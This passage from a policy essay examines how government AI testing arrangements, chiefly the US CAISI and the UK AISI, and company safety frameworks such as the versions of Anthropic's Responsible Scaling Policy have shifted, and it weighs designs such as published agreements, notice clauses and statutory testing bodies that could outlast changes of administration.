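| Testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI (2024) | Consent of both sides | Renegotiated and still running in May 2026 |
| Export rule covering some weights (2025) | A published regulation | Dropped before companies had to comply |

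In these four cases, the legal form of an arrangement mattered less than whether the new officials wanted it.

### A testing body without a permanent head

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, then replaced him with Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, before Burns had finished the formalities of joining (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. In November the director of NIST was still filling in.

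Officials have since renamed CAISI to include "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. The mission statement on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats Lutnick's 2025 statement almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI", and still provides for voluntary agreements.

Other changes matter more than the name. Two former officials said CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Critics fear political appointees could soften CAISI's findings to please the industry, while others think working closer to the president could bring it more influence and money.

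CAISI has also become more secretive. In June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test findings, and the Associated Press reported in November that CAISI had done so. The halt does not cover all of CAISI's work. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on CAISI's draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, and CAISI has assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June. The 2024 agreements did not provide for public reporting on tests, so officials could stop publishing results without breaking any promise to the companies or the public.

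The White House reversed its approach to AI in 2026 under the same president. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the new testing agreements in May as a sharp change from an approach that put rapid innovation first. A month later, the administration forced Anthropic's newest models off the market. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) attributes the change to powerful new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, argued that because officials had earlier dismissed the risks, they had not prepared for them or hired the experts they needed.

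Companies have little protection against another reversal. Executive Order 14409 limits early government access to 30 days, but it includes a standard clause under which it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. If officials kept a company's model for 60 days, the company could not use the order to sue. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, told Politico that there was a "real need for a formal process".

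### How companies rewrite their own promises

Each company that signed the Seoul commitments wrote its own safety framework, so it can change much of what it promised by editing that framework, without any government's agreement.

Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It required Anthropic to have stronger safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, and to pause development and release if it could not provide them in time. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced the policy with version 3.0, which contains no such commitment to pause.

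Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but longer studies of the real danger were inconclusive, and newer models had arrived by the time they finished.
- Governments had moved slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness and economic growth.
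- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. A RAND report had found that protecting weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

Anthropic also argued that if it paused while less careful rivals carried on, it would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

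Anthropic turned some of its old promises into recommendations for the whole industry, including a security standard meant to stop state-backed thieves from stealing model weights. It also removed a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Under the old policy, reaching that threshold would have required the company to argue that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. In return, Anthropic promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals that it describes as nonbinding. It kept its existing safeguards.

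Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that some now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless, and asks why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic can't. Williams and Freund, of the research group GovAI, were also negative at first but came to prefer an honest policy to one the company would not follow. They point out that the pause had always been conditional. A footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. OpenAI wrote a similar exception into its own framework in April 2025.

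The footnote is a fair defence of the company's consistency, but it makes the original promise less useful to a government. If a company will keep a promise only while its rivals do the same, officials need something that binds the rivals too. Williams and Freund draw the same conclusion from Anthropic's reasoning, and in March they thought the company was not pushing hard enough for regulation. Amodei's proposals in November partly addressed that criticism.

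The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Some revision is sensible when models change this fast, but an official who relied on the policy in January would have had to reread it five times by August to know what the company was promising.

### Personal trust and hostility

Sunak's 2023 deal with three chief executives left his successors with the phrase "early or priority access" but no agreed definition. A personal deal can be quick, but it gives later officials little to point to when a company disputes what it agreed to do.

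The best-documented sign of personal hostility is Burns's removal. According to *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, sources told The Washington Post that officials had pushed him out because he used to work at Anthropic, which the administration was fighting at the time. The Commerce Department said only that it had decided to go in a different direction. If the sources are right, the dispute with Anthropic deprived CAISI of a director who understood how frontier developers work.

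In May 2026, two months after Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a spokesperson told Axios that CAISI's partnership with the company was "ongoing" under updated terms. One department can evidently keep testing a company's models while another tries to drive the company out of government, so separate agreements with separate agencies may be safer than a single deal that depends on the president's goodwill.

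Fear also affects what companies say. Industry representatives told Politico that they were wary of pressing the White House to explain its policy in case it responded with export controls. PYMNTS relays one adviser to frontier developers as saying that the developers seemed to be "walking on eggshells". Officials who hear no complaints may wrongly conclude that a company accepts a new demand, and then be surprised when it resists under a friendlier administration.

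### Designs that outlast their authors

Publishing the text of an agreement is the easiest improvement. Outsiders don't know what changed when CAISI renegotiated its 2024 agreements, so they can't tell whether either side is keeping the new terms. A published text would also show a new director what the company agreed to do. Officials could keep test questions and security details in a confidential annex. But publication doesn't stop a company from leaving, as when Anthropic publicly dropped its pause commitment.

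An agreement could also require either side to give notice, perhaps 90 days, before withdrawing. With that notice, AISI could have proposed joint testing with the Americans in September 2026, before it lost access to a new model. Ninety days is rarely long enough to pass a law, but it may be enough to use an existing power. The notice clause would be voluntary unless the parties put it in a binding contract. A company could also avoid it by staying in the agreement and delivering its models late.

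Governments can announce in advance what would make them legislate. Britain tried this in 2024, but its conditions were too vague for companies to know when they had met them. A minister could instead promise a bill if any frontier developer releases a model in Britain without giving AISI two weeks' access first. Everyone could see whether that had happened, and a new minister who ignored such a release would have to explain why. But a new government could still abandon the promise. Companies may also do just enough to avoid triggering the bill, much as European carmakers met their interim target and then slowed down.

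**A testing body in statute.** Lutnick could rename and redirect CAISI by announcement because Congress had not fixed its purpose in law. A statute could fix that purpose and require CAISI to publish a summary of each test, so that officials could not quietly stop testing. Protecting the director would be harder. In June 2026, the Supreme Court backed Trump's removal of a Federal Trade Commission member, so Congress may be unable to stop a president from dismissing the head of a testing body. A president could also leave the post empty.

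FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a federally funded research centre alongside CAISI. An outside organisation, such as a university or non-profit, runs such a centre under a long-term agreement with the government. The centre's scientists would be less exposed to a change of commerce secretary, but the department would still decide much of what they worked on and could decline to renew the agreement. The centre would also need the companies' consent to test their models unless Congress gave it a right of access to them.

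Legislators who distrust permanent regulation might accept a backstop power to demand model access that lapses after five years unless they renew it. They would then have to check whether the power still suited the technology. Until it lapsed, a company would face the same legal risk whoever was in office. In the final year, a company could stall in the hope that the power would lapse. Legislators could reduce that risk by voting on renewal a year early and letting officials finish any case they had already opened. But legislators can't make officials use the power. The European Commission gained a backstop power over phone chargers in 2014 and spent years seeking another voluntary agreement instead.

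Funding a testing body for several years at a time would let it hire specialists who might otherwise worry about losing their jobs after an election. It would also make the body less dependent on the companies it tests, one of which, Anthropic, has promised to supply computing power for government testing. CAISI, the US testing body, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the ABC News report. Executive Order 14409 provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear how agencies would pay for some of the work. Legislators could still cancel multi-year funding later, and even a well-funded tester can do little before release if a company withholds its model.

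### The case for staying informal

Informal arrangements can adapt faster than law. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) accepts that technology changes faster than legislation but argues that voluntary review does not by itself make companies accountable. CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its testing programme in May 2026 without waiting for Congress. Anthropic recalls that language models were essentially chat interfaces when it wrote its first safety policy in 2023. They now browse the web, run code and act on their own, so a detailed testing law from 2023 would probably have needed rewriting already.

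Like Wu's defence of threats, this is a stronger argument against writing test methods into a statute than against a legal right to see a model. Under an informal agreement, either side can also reduce its commitments as quickly as it can add to them.

A statute also has a weakness, because somebody has to enforce it. In 2024 Congress passed a law that barred app stores from carrying TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The law took effect on 19 January 2025. The next day, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he repeatedly extended that order. TikTok kept operating. Companies similarly escaped the export rule when the Commerce Department abandoned it that May.

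The unenforced law still influenced companies. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their American app stores until 13 February, after the attorney general had assured them in writing that they would not face penalties. They had reason to be careful, because the law allowed fines of up to $5,000 per user and a later administration might have tried to collect them. An AI company that ignored a testing law that one president did not enforce would risk penalties under the next.
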